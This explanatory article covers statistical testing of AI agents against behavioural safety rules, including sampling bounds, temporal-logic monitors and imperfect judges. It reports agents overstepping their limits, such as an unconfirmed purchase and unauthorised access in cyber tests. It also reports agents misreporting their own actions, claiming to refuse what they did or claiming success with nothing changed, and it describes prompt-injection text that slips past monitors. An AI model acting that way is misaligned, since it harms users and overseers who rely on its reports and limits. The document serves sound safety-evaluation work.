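# Statistical testing of AI agents against behavioural safety specifications

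## What does it mean to test an agent statistically against a safety rule?

To test an AI agent statistically against a safety rule, engineers run the agent many times, check each run against the written rule, and infer how often the agent breaks it, with a stated chance of error. They use this method when a system behaves differently from one run to the next and nobody can predict its behaviour by reading its code. Both conditions hold for agents built on language models. The statistical methods are much older and come from factory inspection.

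### The agent, the run and the rule

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions, such as searching a database or moving money. In most current agents, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) chooses each action, and ordinary software then executes it and returns the result. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, defines an agent by its instructions, the tools it can call, the language model with its settings, and the control logic that connects the steps. Replacing any of these four parts produces a different agent for the purposes of testing.

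A run is one complete execution of the agent in its environment, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. Some authors call this a "trace" or "trajectory".

Suppose that a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order, asks a manager for approval where necessary and sends the payment. Its one safety rule is that it never pays more than $1,000 without human approval of that payment earlier in the run. The words "of that payment" matter, because a manager who approves $1,200 for one supplier has not approved $5,000 for another. According to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break*, finance departments are likewise tying each authorisation to the exact amount, recipient and account, so that an agent cannot alter the transaction afterwards.

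Agents already do this kind of work. In August 2026 the software company Coupa announced that its agent had prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in five weeks (PYMNTS, *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*). A human or a separate system must approve the release of the money, so the agent can complete a forbidden payment only if that control fails. Other agents have had more freedom. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a purchase that OpenAI's Operator made without the user's confirmation.

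A behavioural safety specification is a rule precise enough that every run either satisfies or violates it. The payment rule is not yet that precise, because it leaves unclear whether two payments of $600 on one invoice count as $1,200. One way to make it precise is to write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A run with five unapproved payments counts as one violating run, the same as a run with one. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) follows this convention. It counts a run as unsafe if at least one executed action breaks a safety criterion, and ignores actions that the agent only proposed or that the system blocked.

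### The violation probability

The quantity under test is the violation probability, p, which is the chance that a run violates the specification when the tester draws its task, users and conditions from a stated distribution, called the test distribution. For the payment agent, this might be a random sample of last year's invoices, with simulated managers who answer some requests for approval and ignore others.

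Chance affects both which invoice is drawn and what the agent does with it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency, separates these two sources and explains why the difference matters for repairing the agent. One payment agent might break the rule on every foreign-currency invoice, and such invoices might make up 1% of the total. Another might break it 1% of the time on any invoice. Both have p = 1%, but the company can fix the first by sending foreign-currency invoices to a person and has no such remedy for the second.

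An agent's violation probability depends on the test distribution. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that placed two older models in 1,500 generated scenarios and counted the prohibited money transfers they attempted or completed. Mistral 7B complied with the rule in the baseline scenarios but violated it in 76% of those with ambiguous conditions. A test distribution split equally between the two types of scenario would give a violation probability of 38%, while a test using only baseline scenarios would have found no violations.

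### "Never" and "at most this often"

The company could want to show that its agent never makes an unapproved payment above $1,000, or it could want to show the weaker claim that the agent does so in at most a share θ of runs. The threshold θ is the highest violation probability that the requirement allows.

A single violation disproves the claim that an agent never breaks a safety rule, but it does not show how often violations occur. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents, or about two per 100,000 runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). A misconfigured test environment had made the access possible. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models,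 ran one evaluation 122 times across seven models and recorded unsanctioned action against outside targets in 10 of the runs, or 8%, as reported in Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. The models and conditions differed, so the figures do not rank the agents. Both results disprove "never", but the second rate is thousands of times the first, and that difference matters to anyone deciding how to respond.

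No number of runs without a violation can prove that an agent never breaks a safety rule. That takes a proof that covers every possible run. If runs are independent and the agent breaks the rule with probability p in each, the chance of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)^n, which is above zero whenever p is below 1. An agent that breaks the rule once in 1,000 runs on average has a 90% chance of completing 100 runs without a violation and a 37% chance of completing 1,000.

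Sampling can provide evidence for or against the weaker claim. If θ = 1%, a single violation in 300 runs does not refute the claim, since an agent that meets the requirement will often produce one. Twelve violations would nearly refute it, because an agent with p = 1% would produce twelve or more in fewer than one in 10,000 tests of 300 runs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) recommends stating safety requirements for such agents in this probabilistic form, because the same prompt can lead to different sequences of actions.

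The threshold θ cannot be chosen by statistics alone. At p = 1%, an agent that handled 2,395 payments, one per run, would break the rule in about 24 of those runs. Whether that is tolerable depends on the size of the payments and the chance of recovering the money. For some rules, even the lowest threshold that testing can reach will be too high.

### The test and its two errors

A statistical test sets two hypotheses against each other and rejects the first only on sufficient evidence. For a safety rule, the hypothesis to reject is that the agent is unsafe:

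- H₀: p > θ (the agent breaks the rule more often than the requirement allows)
- H₁: p ≤ θ (the agent meets the requirement)

The agent passes when the runs give enough evidence to reject H₀, the hypothesis that it is unsafe. This puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. If the tester started from the hypothesis that the agent is safe, five clean runs would give no reason to reject it, and the agent would pass because it had barely been tested. Bhardwaj does start from the hypothesis that a change to the agent has not made it worse, which suits a developer who wants few false alarms after each update. The framework adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to keep small samples from counting as success.

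Either decision can be wrong. False assurance means passing an agent whose violation probability exceeds θ. False rejection means failing an agent that is in fact safe. Suppose the company sets θ = 1%, runs the payment agent 300 times and passes it only if all 300 runs are clean. The chance of a pass then depends on the true p, which the company does not know:

| True violation probability | Chance that the agent passes |
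|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| just above 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

The false assurance rate, α, is the largest chance that an agent above the threshold passes. In this test it is 4.9%, for an agent barely above the threshold. The false rejection rate, β, depends on which safe agents it covers. An agent with p = 0.9% meets the requirement but fails this test 93% of the time, because 300 runs are too few to distinguish 0.9% from 1%. Testers therefore promise a low false rejection rate only to agents that are safe by a stated margin. If the margin requires p to be at most 0.1%, β is 26%.

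Younes and Simmons, who introduced this kind of test to computer science, put such a band on both sides of the threshold θ. They called it the indifference region and accepted either verdict within it. For a safety rule, it is wiser to place the whole band below θ, because otherwise an agent slightly worse than the rule allows can pass with probability greater than α.

For a fixed number of runs, lowering one error rate raises the other. If the company allowed one violation in its 300 runs, an agent with p = 0.1% would pass 96% of the time instead of 74%, but an agent at the threshold would pass 20% of the time. Lowering both rates takes more runs. The errors also have different consequences. A false rejection means that staff keep paying invoices by hand, while a false assurance means unapproved payments that everyone believes are rare.

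### What 95% confidence means

When α is 5%, testers usually report a pass "with 95% confidence". This figure describes the test procedure, which gives any agent above the threshold at most a 5% chance of passing. An agent that passes does not necessarily have a 95% probability of being safe.

Suppose that 100 candidate agents take the 300-run test. 90 are unsafe, with p just above 1%, and 10 are safe, with p = 0.1%. On average, about 4.4 unsafe agents and 7.4 safe ones pass, so about 37% of the agents that pass are unsafe, even though the test worked as designed. If 10 were unsafe and 90 safe, fewer than 1% of the agents that pass the same test would be unsafe. To turn a pass into a probability of safety, a tester must therefore estimate how likely the agent was to be safe before testing, and people can reasonably disagree about that for a new agent.

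The mistake is easy to make. Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, first define their error rates correctly, as the probability of a wrong verdict given the truth. A page later they list the guarantees in reverse, as the probability that a hypothesis is true given the verdict, with the same bounds. Those reversed bounds do not follow from the test. (They also use the letters the other way round: their α limits the chance of rejecting a system that meets the requirement, and their β the chance of accepting one that does not.)

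### From factory lots to computer programs

The paper's title names the older technique, acceptance sampling, in which a buyer who cannot examine every item in a shipment inspects a random sample and accepts or refuses the whole lot based on the number of defects. The buyer risks accepting a bad lot and the manufacturer risks having a good one refused, which are the two errors described above. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald, at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, developed sequential analysis, in which the inspector reviews the evidence after each item and stops once there is enough to decide. The method often needed far fewer items than a fixed-size sample, and the US government restricted its circulation until the war was nearly over. Wald published it in 1945.

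In 2002 Younes and Simmons applied the idea to programs and other systems with random behaviour. They checked each simulated run against a temporal-logic formula, as an inspector checks a manufactured item against a list of defects, and fed the results to Wald's test. The procedure needed only the ability to generate runs, not a particular mathematical description of the system, and they intended it for systems whose timing was too complicated for the exact methods then available. This began statistical model checking, which tests a probabilistic requirement by sampling runs, checking each against a formal specification and applying a statistical test. Legay, Lukina and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical model checking*, date the field from 2002, and the first problem they list is deciding whether the probability of satisfying a formula reaches a given threshold.

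### Why language-model agents invite this treatment

Language-model agents behave randomly, even at settings that should prevent it. A model produces text piece by piece, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each choice. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most likely piece, so identical inputs should give identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested this with 60,000 runs on a standard set of 500 software-repair tasks, repeating the whole set ten times for each configuration. At temperature 0, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across repetitions. Rounding in computer arithmetic and the way servers group requests are enough to change a word, and runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to different strategies. Another agent, at its normal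 temperature, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% of tasks on all five of five attempts. The study measured task success rather than safety, but if a one-word difference can decide whether a repair works, it can plausibly also decide whether a payment agent asks its manager first.

Language-model agents are opaque. Established tools such as PRISM calculate the probability of a violation exactly, but they need an explicit model, which is a written description of the system's states and the probabilities of moving between them. Bhardwaj considers such a model infeasible for language-model agents, because their states include free text and are effectively infinite in number. Sampling does not require such a model. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) demonstrates this on a small scale, using an existing statistical model checker, MultiVeStA, to analyse a simulated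 population in which a language model controlled one member. The analysis measured how many members were content rather than testing a safety rule, and it needed 20 simulations with the language model and 20 without it.

The 20 simulations took about two seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds, nearly two and a half hours, with it. Testing can also be expensive. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run of an agent built on a leading model at $5 to $15, so the 300-run payment test would cost $1,500 to $4,500 for each new version of the agent.

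## How does a written rule become a verdict on a run?

A statistical test needs a yes-or-no verdict on every run. To get one, the tester chooses which events to record, writes the rule as a formula about those events, and runs a monitor, a program or judge that checks each recorded run against the rule. The test then counts the violations the monitor reports. If the monitor checks the wrong rule or misses violations, adding more runs won't correct the count.

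### Choosing the events

The payment rule forbids the agent to pay more than $1,000 without human approval of that payment earlier in the run. Two kinds of event decide whether a run breaks it. For each payment, which the tester identifies by its invoice, recipient and exact amount, the log must show:

- *ok*: a manager approves this payment
- *pay*: the bank sends this payment, and the total sent on its invoice now exceeds $1,000

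Under the second definition, if an agent makes two $600 payments on one invoice, the second needs approval because it brings the total to $1,200. The monitor doesn't need to track anything else the agent does.

If the log lacks one of these events, even a correct formula gives useless verdicts. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as a transfer or a deletion. They checked the rules against recorded runs from AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which attackers plant instructions for the agent to find. The recordings contained no approvals, so on the banking tasks the monitor gave the same verdicts as a check for transfers alone would have. It flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the runs without an attack, because ordinary banking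 tasks involve transfers too.

Matching log entries to events can also introduce errors. Kekatos and colleagues searched for approvals by keyword, but one keyword, "ack", matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. Correcting this and a similar error raised the share of successful attacks flagged across all tasks from 61.6% to 70.1%.

### From formula to monitor

The tester can write the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL). Its main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"), which combine with ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or". The original logic describes runs that never end. Most agent runs do end, so testers can use LTLf, a version for finite runs with the same grammar. For one payment, the rule becomes:

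(¬pay U ok) ∨ G ¬pay

In words, either the payment does not go out until a manager approves it, or it does not go out at all. Without the second half, a run in which approval never comes and the agent rightly pays nothing would count as a violation.

A run may contain many payments, and the formula must hold for each. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a rule language for agents that use tools, collects the items that occur in a run, puts each one into the formula and checks the resulting formulas separately.

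Software can turn any LTLf formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the run one step at a time. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2014) gives a direct way to construct an automaton that accepts exactly the finite runs that satisfy the formula. The number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, but the payment rule needs only three. The automaton starts in "waiting" and moves permanently to "approved" if the approval comes first, or to "violated" if the payment goes out first.

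Here is the monitor for a $5,000 payment to a supplier called Acme, on two runs:

| Step | Run A | Monitor | Run B | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads Acme's invoice | waiting | Agent reads Acme's invoice | waiting |
| 2 | Agent asks for approval | waiting | Agent asks for approval | waiting |
| 3 | Manager approves $5,000 to Acme | approved | Manager approves $1,200 to Brandt | waiting |
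| 4 | Bank sends $5,000 to Acme | approved | Bank sends $5,000 to Acme | violated |
| 5 | Agent closes the invoice | approved | Manager approves $5,000 to Acme | violated |

Run A satisfies the rule, but Run B violates it because the approval in step 3 was for another payment and the approval in step 5 came too late.

The formula would still pass run A if the agent sent the $5,000 twice after step 3. If one approval should cover only one payment, the monitor must return to "waiting" each time the payment goes out. If φ is the formula above, the stricter rule is φ ∧ G(pay → ●φ), where ∧ means "and", → means "implies" and ● means "from the next step on, if there is one". The English rule left open whether one approval could cover several payments, and people often notice such gaps only when someone writes the formula.

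Computing the verdict is the reliable part of the process. Kekatos and colleagues gave three existing monitors the same formulas and the same logs of 483 attacks. All three, including one built on a formally verified core, flagged the same 347 attacks.

### Why finite runs need time bounds

Suppose the company adds a second rule, that the agent eventually enters every payment in the ledger. While the agent is still working, nobody can show that it has broken this rule, because the entry might come at the next step. Elkoussy and Perez therefore judge rules of this kind only after the run is over. A single step can violate an "always" rule, but nobody can confirm that the agent has kept it until the run ends.

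For an agent that handles one invoice and stops, the end of the run settles both. An agent that works through an inbox indefinitely has no such end. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues that a finite recording of such a system is only the beginning of a longer behaviour, so a logic for completed finite runs does not suit it. The tester can avoid the problem by writing a time limit into each rule. For example, the agent must enter every payment within 24 hours, and it must make no unapproved payment during a 30-day run. The 24-hour rule needs more than LTL, which can order events but cannot measure the time between them. Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators, as *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains. If the tester stops a run before a rule's time limit, the verdict may remain open.

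The bound also affects the violation probability. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking the payment rule on each invoice, independently of the others, a run of one invoice has p = 0.1% and a run of 100 invoices has p = 9.5%. With a threshold of 1%, the agent would pass under the first definition of a run and fail under the second.

### Probability bounds and safety margins

An LTLf formula gives a verdict on one run, while the company's requirement concerns how often runs fail. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express the whole requirement, because it puts a probability bound around a property of runs:

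P≤0.01 [ F≤50 violation ]

This means the probability of reaching a violation within 50 steps is at most 1%. No single run can satisfy or violate that statement. The monitor checks each run against the part in brackets, and the statistical test decides whether the bound holds.

PCTL also allows one probability bound inside another. For example, the company could require that whenever a large invoice arrives, the agent has at least a 98% chance of asking for approval within ten steps. To test this directly, the company would have to return the agent to each point where a large invoice arrived and run it many times from there.

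Signal temporal logic (STL) was designed for quantities that change over time, such as speed or temperature. Besides the verdict, it gives each run a robustness value, which measures how far the run was from the boundary between satisfying and violating the rule. For the rule "x always stays at or below c", the robustness value is the smallest value of c − x during the run. For the rule "x is eventually at or below c", it is the largest. When a rule joins two conditions with "and", its robustness value is the smaller of the two conditions' values, and when it joins them with "or", it is the larger.

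For the payment agent, x could be the highest total sent on any invoice without the approval the rule requires, with c = $1,000. A run with x = $120 has a robustness value of $880, a run with x = $990 has a value of $10, and a run with x = $5,000 has a value of −$4,000. The first two runs both pass, but the second came much closer to a violation. Some methods of searching for rare violations use how close a run came, whereas a test that only counts violations discards it.

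Robustness values suit amounts better than events. An approval either came before the payment or did not, and there is no obvious distance between those two outcomes. If a rule combines dollars with minutes, the tester must choose a common scale, and that choice affects which runs look close to failure.

### When a language model writes the formula

Translating written rules into formulas takes expertise, so organisations with hundreds of rules may want a language model to do it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* treats this translation as the main bottleneck in applying formal methods to agents, and reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one planning benchmark had the correct meaning.

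Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well models translate descriptions of planning tasks, such as stacking blocks, into a formal planning language, and compared the meaning of each translation with that of a correct version. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were grammatical and 94.4% described a solvable task, but only 24.8% described the right task. The best model with extra training reached 34.2%. These are 2024 models, and a planning language describes starting points and goals rather than rules about behaviour.

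Newer models do better on temporal logic, at least in a small trial. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. The models' first-attempt success rates ranged from 63% to 83%. Difficulty depended more on the kind of statement than on its length. All six models always succeeded on a long requirement with a clear "until" structure, but only 17% of translations were correct for a short requirement that allowed manual override except under two conditions.

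The payment rule has the same "not allowed, except" form. A typical mistake is to write "if a manager approves the payment, the agent may send it". In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a run in which the agent sends $5,000 without approval satisfies this formula. Newcomb and Ochoa found 23 formulas that could be true in this way even though the requirement was broken.

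Other studies assess a formula's grammar separately from its connection to the system's events. *GinSign* (2025) reports that an earlier translator, Lang2LTL, arranged the temporal operators correctly in every test, but got both the operators and the events right in only 38.8% to 73.6% of cases, depending on the domain. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a specialised translator, produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time and formulas with the intended meaning 27.8% of the time. Its test set differs from Newcomb and Ochoa's, so the two success rates are not directly comparable. Both results suggest that correct structure is poor evidence that a formula has the intended meaning.

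A wrong formula affects every run in the same way, so a larger sample does not average the error out. If the company tests its agent with the mistaken "if" formula, 300 clean runs are evidence that the agent rarely breaks that formula. They may not be evidence about unapproved payments, because an agent that never asks for approval would also have a clean record. A formula that is too strict fails safe agents.

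Before the test, the company can check the formula on runs whose correct verdict it already knows. For the payment rule, these would include runs A and B, the split $600 payments, the payment sent twice, and a run with no approval at all. The mistaken formula would give the wrong verdict on the last run. Elkoussy and Perez avoid translation by having people write the rules directly in terms of the agent's tools, which is practical when there are few rules.

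### The agent's words and the state of the environment

Checking a formula about payments requires a trustworthy record of them. The agent's own report is the easiest record to obtain, but it can be wrong. The agent may say it refuses a request it has already carried out, or claim an action it never took.

*LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) measured how often this happens. The benchmark gives an agent control of a real Linux computer and has 819 dangerous tasks, such as stopping a security service or sending out a password. These are 117 basic tasks and six variants of each that disguise the request. After every conversation, a program inspects the computer, and a language model judges from this inspection whether the dangerous operation took place. Another language model judges only the agent's words. Another program restores the computer so that one run cannot affect the next.

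On the basic tasks, six models completed between 40.64% and 71.51% of the dangerous operations. In 2.87% to 4.84% of cases, the agent refused in words but had carried out the operation. In 4.56% to 6.02%, it claimed success but had changed nothing.

In Zhang and colleagues' totals, judging by words alone gives all six models a violation rate that is higher than, or practically the same as, the rate from the state of the computer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates are 42.4% and 40.6%. This contradicts their conclusion that judging by words alone makes agents look safer than they are. Missed violations and false ones roughly cancelled because violations were about as common as safe outcomes. They would not cancel for an agent that rarely commits violations. Sonnet's words falsely indicated a violation in about 8% of the cases in which none had occurred. At that rate, if real violations occurred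 in one run in 1,000, almost every violation found from words alone would be false.

*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes each test specify which evidence to check. The test, called an executable safety case, has three parts: a goal (the violation to look for), a starting state that software sets up the same way every time, and a verifier (a short program that decides whether the violation happened). For the payment agent, the goal could be "a $5,000 payment goes out without approval". The starting state would hold an unpaid invoice and a manager who does not answer, and the verifier would query the bank and the approval system.

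Feng and colleagues' verifiers check the state of the environment first. If that is not enough to decide, they use the record of tool calls. They use the agent's words only when the words are the violation, as when the agent reveals a password. Tool calls rank below the state because a recorded call may have failed. Language models generated the cases by combining 124 types of risk, 77 methods of attack and 30 environments, and 1,600 cases remained after filtering.

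In these tests, a language model plays the attacker and adapts its messages to the agent's replies. Across four agent products, the attacks succeeded in 90.6% of runs on average, and in 93.9% when the attacker could also alter the agent's tool results. These rates were measured under determined attack, so they do not estimate the probability of a violation on ordinary invoices.

When the attacking model reports failure, the system records "no violation" without running the verifier. This saves effort and prevents false alarms, but it misses any violation the attacking model did not detect, which is a weakness when estimating a rate. For a safety claim, it would be better to run the verifier every time.

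The final state of the environment is not always enough either. A bank balance shows that $5,000 has gone, but not whether the payment was approved first. The payment rule concerns order, so its monitor needs time-stamped records from the bank and the approval system. These must be records that neither the agent nor an attacker can tamper with. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules about where a recipient's details had come from, and found that one planted line of text made a simple version of the check miss 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The planted text no longer worked once the check tied each detail to the lookup that produced it.

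Some violations leave no trace in any database. If the company also forbids its agent to mislead suppliers, checking that rule requires reading the messages, and in a large test a language model usually does this.

### Monitors that miss violations

Suppose a monitor catches a share s of violations and never raises a false alarm. The chance that it flags a run is then s × p, so a clean record puts a limit on s × p rather than on p. With a perfect monitor, 299 clean runs support "at most 1%" at 95% confidence, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. With s = 0.8, the monitor flags only 0.8% of runs when the agent breaks the rule in 1% of them. The company then needs 373 clean runs to support the same claim, because 373 is the smallest n for which 0.992^n is at most 5%. If it stops at 299, it can claim only that p is at most about 1.25%.

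Real values of s vary widely. Feng and colleagues tested guard models, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe behaviour, on their own recorded runs. The table shows the share of violations that four of them caught, and how many clean runs each would need to support the 1% claim if it raised no false alarms:

| Monitor | Share of violations caught (s) | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
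| Perfect monitor | 1 | 299 |
| Guard model trained on Feng and colleagues' data | 0.903 | 331 |
| AgentDoG | 0.742 | 403 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.468 | 639 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.258 | 1,160 |

The best of these models caught only 77.9% of violations on another benchmark, which would raise the number of runs it needs from 331 to 384. A value of s therefore holds only for violations like those used to measure it. If a monitor never detects a particular kind of violation, no number of runs will reveal it.

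The tester must also allow for uncertainty in s. If the monitor catches 16 of 20 known violations, the best estimate is 0.8, but the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.6. At 0.6, the company needs 498 clean runs. The estimate of s and the test each have a 5% chance of error, so the company's overall confidence is 90% rather than 95%. To keep 95% overall, it can limit each chance of error to 2.5%.

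### False alarms and human labels

False alarms make clean records rare, but they do not weaken the evidence from a clean record, because they can only add flags. Suppose the payment agent has p = 0.1% and the monitor catches 90% of violations but also flags 2% of harmless runs. The monitor then flags about 2.1% of all runs, and about 96% of those flags are false. In a 300-run test that allows no flags, this agent would pass 0.2% of the time, compared with 74% under a perfect monitor.

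The simplest remedy is for a person to read every flagged run and discard the false alarms. That leaves only the missed violations, which the calculation with s covers. When there are too many flags to read, the tester can correct the rate statistically. If f is the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags, the overall share of flagged runs is:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

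p = (q − f) / (s − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this calculation for language-model judges. People label a sample of runs, and comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts gives estimates of s and f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a method for deciding how many runs of each kind people should label.

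The correction works poorly when violations are rare. Suppose the monitor flags 29 of 1,000 runs, with s = 0.9 and f = 2%. The corrected violation probability is 1.0%. But if the 2% comes from four false alarms among 200 harmless runs that people labelled, the true f could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 5%. The corrected figure then ranges from 2.6% to below zero, even if q and s are exactly right.

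In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one correction relied on three labelled examples of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled examples for each of two conditions. The correction reduced the difference between the conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a weak judge makes the correction less reliable, because its s − f is small and dividing by it magnifies every error.

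Random sampling also yields few violations to label. At p = 1%, 500 runs contain about five, far too few to estimate s. The tester can add runs with planted violations, but these may be easier to catch than the ones the agent produces by itself.

Even a good judge may be too inaccurate for a strict threshold. When people checked 351 of Zhang and colleagues' cases, they disagreed with the verdict based on the computer's state in 1.99% of cases and with the verdict based on the agent's words in 3.99%. Errors of that size matter little when agents complete 40% or more of the dangerous operations, but they are larger than the violation rate that a 1% threshold allows.

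## How many runs does it take to support a claim that violations are rare?

The number of runs needed depends mainly on the maximum violation rate being claimed. At 95% confidence, the company needs 299 runs without a violation to claim that its payment agent breaks the approval rule in at most 1% of runs, and about 3 million to claim at most one in a million. Both figures hold only if the monitor makes no mistakes and the runs are independent, so 299 invoices generated from ten templates may provide much less evidence than 299 unrelated ones.

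### The clean-record bound

An agent that breaks the rule with probability θ in each run has a (1 − θ)^n chance of completing n runs without a violation, and a worse agent has a smaller chance. To keep the false assurance rate at or below α, the tester needs enough runs that

(1 − θ)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − θ), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − θ)

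For α = 5% and θ = 1%, the right-hand side is −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.07, so the test needs 299 runs. The table also shows the cost of testing each version of the agent at Bhardwaj's $5 to $15 a run.

| Threshold (θ) | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Clean runs at 99% confidence | Cost at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | $1,500 to $4,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | $15,000 to $45,000 |
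| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | $150,000 to $450,000 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million | $15 million to $45 million |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more runs, while dividing the violation-rate threshold by ten requires ten times as many.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answers. When θ is small, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is about 3/θ. Equivalently, after n clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the violation probability is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety benchmarks, including AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. If a model produced no harmful answer to any of them, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful answers to prompts of that kind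 would be 0.57%, compared with 0.58% by the rule of three.

The rule of three is less accurate for very small tests. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) discusses a policy that lets an agent act unattended after a human has approved ten of its actions without a failure. Ten clean runs put the upper limit on the failure rate at 26%, or 30% by the rule of three, so they are weak evidence that failures are rare. The same paper warns against treating a limit on the failure rate per action as a limit on the total risk over many actions. An agent that fails in 0.5% of its actions has a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions.

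The clean-record test also rejects many agents that meet the requirement. A payment agent with p = 0.1% passes the 299-run test only 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would need a violation probability of about 0.017%, 58 times lower than the threshold.

### Allowing a few violations

The company can reject fewer safe agents by running a longer test and tolerating some violations. A fixed sampling plan consists of two numbers: the tester performs n runs, and the agent passes if at most c of them violate the rule. The plan keeps the false assurance rate at or below α if an agent at the threshold has at most an α chance of producing c or fewer violations:

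Σ (from i = 0 to c) C(n, i) θ^i (1 − θ)^(n − i) ≤ α

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs are violations. With c = 0, the formula reduces to the clean-record bound. With c = 1 and θ = 1%, the smallest n that gives 95% confidence is 473. An agent whose violation rate is exactly 1% then has a 0.9% chance of no violations and a 4.1% chance of exactly one, which total just under 5%.

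Each plan below gives an agent at or above the 1% threshold at most a 5% chance of passing:

| Violations allowed (c) | Runs (n) | Chance of passing if p = 0.1% | Chance of passing if p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 99.9% | 57% |

If the company expects its agent to have a violation probability near 0.1%, the plan that allows two violations roughly doubles the number of runs and reduces false rejections from 26% to 3%. Agents closer to the threshold need much longer tests. To pass an agent with p = 0.5% at least 95% of the time, the company would need about 3,100 runs and would have to allow 22 violations. *Simulation + Hypothesis Testing for Solving the Probabilistic Model Checking Problem* (Legay and Viswanathan, 2009) lists the clean-record plan as optimal when a safe system is one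 that never violates the rule.

The tester must choose c, the number of violations allowed, before the test starts. Suppose the tester plans for 299 clean runs, sees one violation and then extends the test to 473 runs, where one violation is allowed. An agent at the threshold now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Sequential tests let the tester decide during the test whether to continue, but they use different limits.

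### Estimating the violation probability

A test gives only a verdict on one threshold, whereas estimation gives a range of plausible values for p. *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) points out that an interval can also serve as a test. The agent passes if the whole interval lies below the threshold and fails if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval contains the threshold, the result is inconclusive.

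The standard exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Suppose the payment agent violates the rule in 3 of 1,000 runs. The upper limit of the 95% interval is the violation rate at which the chance of three or fewer violations is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which the chance of three or more is 2.5%. The interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%, so the data are compatible with rates that differ by a factor of 14.

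If no test run violates the rule, the lower limit on the violation rate is zero, however many runs there were. The result is therefore consistent both with an agent that never breaks the rule and with one that breaks it once in 100,000 runs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) ran into this limitation in one of its settings, which produced no harmful outputs.

Only the upper limit matters for a safety claim, so the tester can put the whole 5% chance of error on that side. This choice is easy to overlook because statistical software often reports two-sided intervals. With 299 clean runs, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval is 1.23%, and lowering it to 1% takes 368 clean runs.

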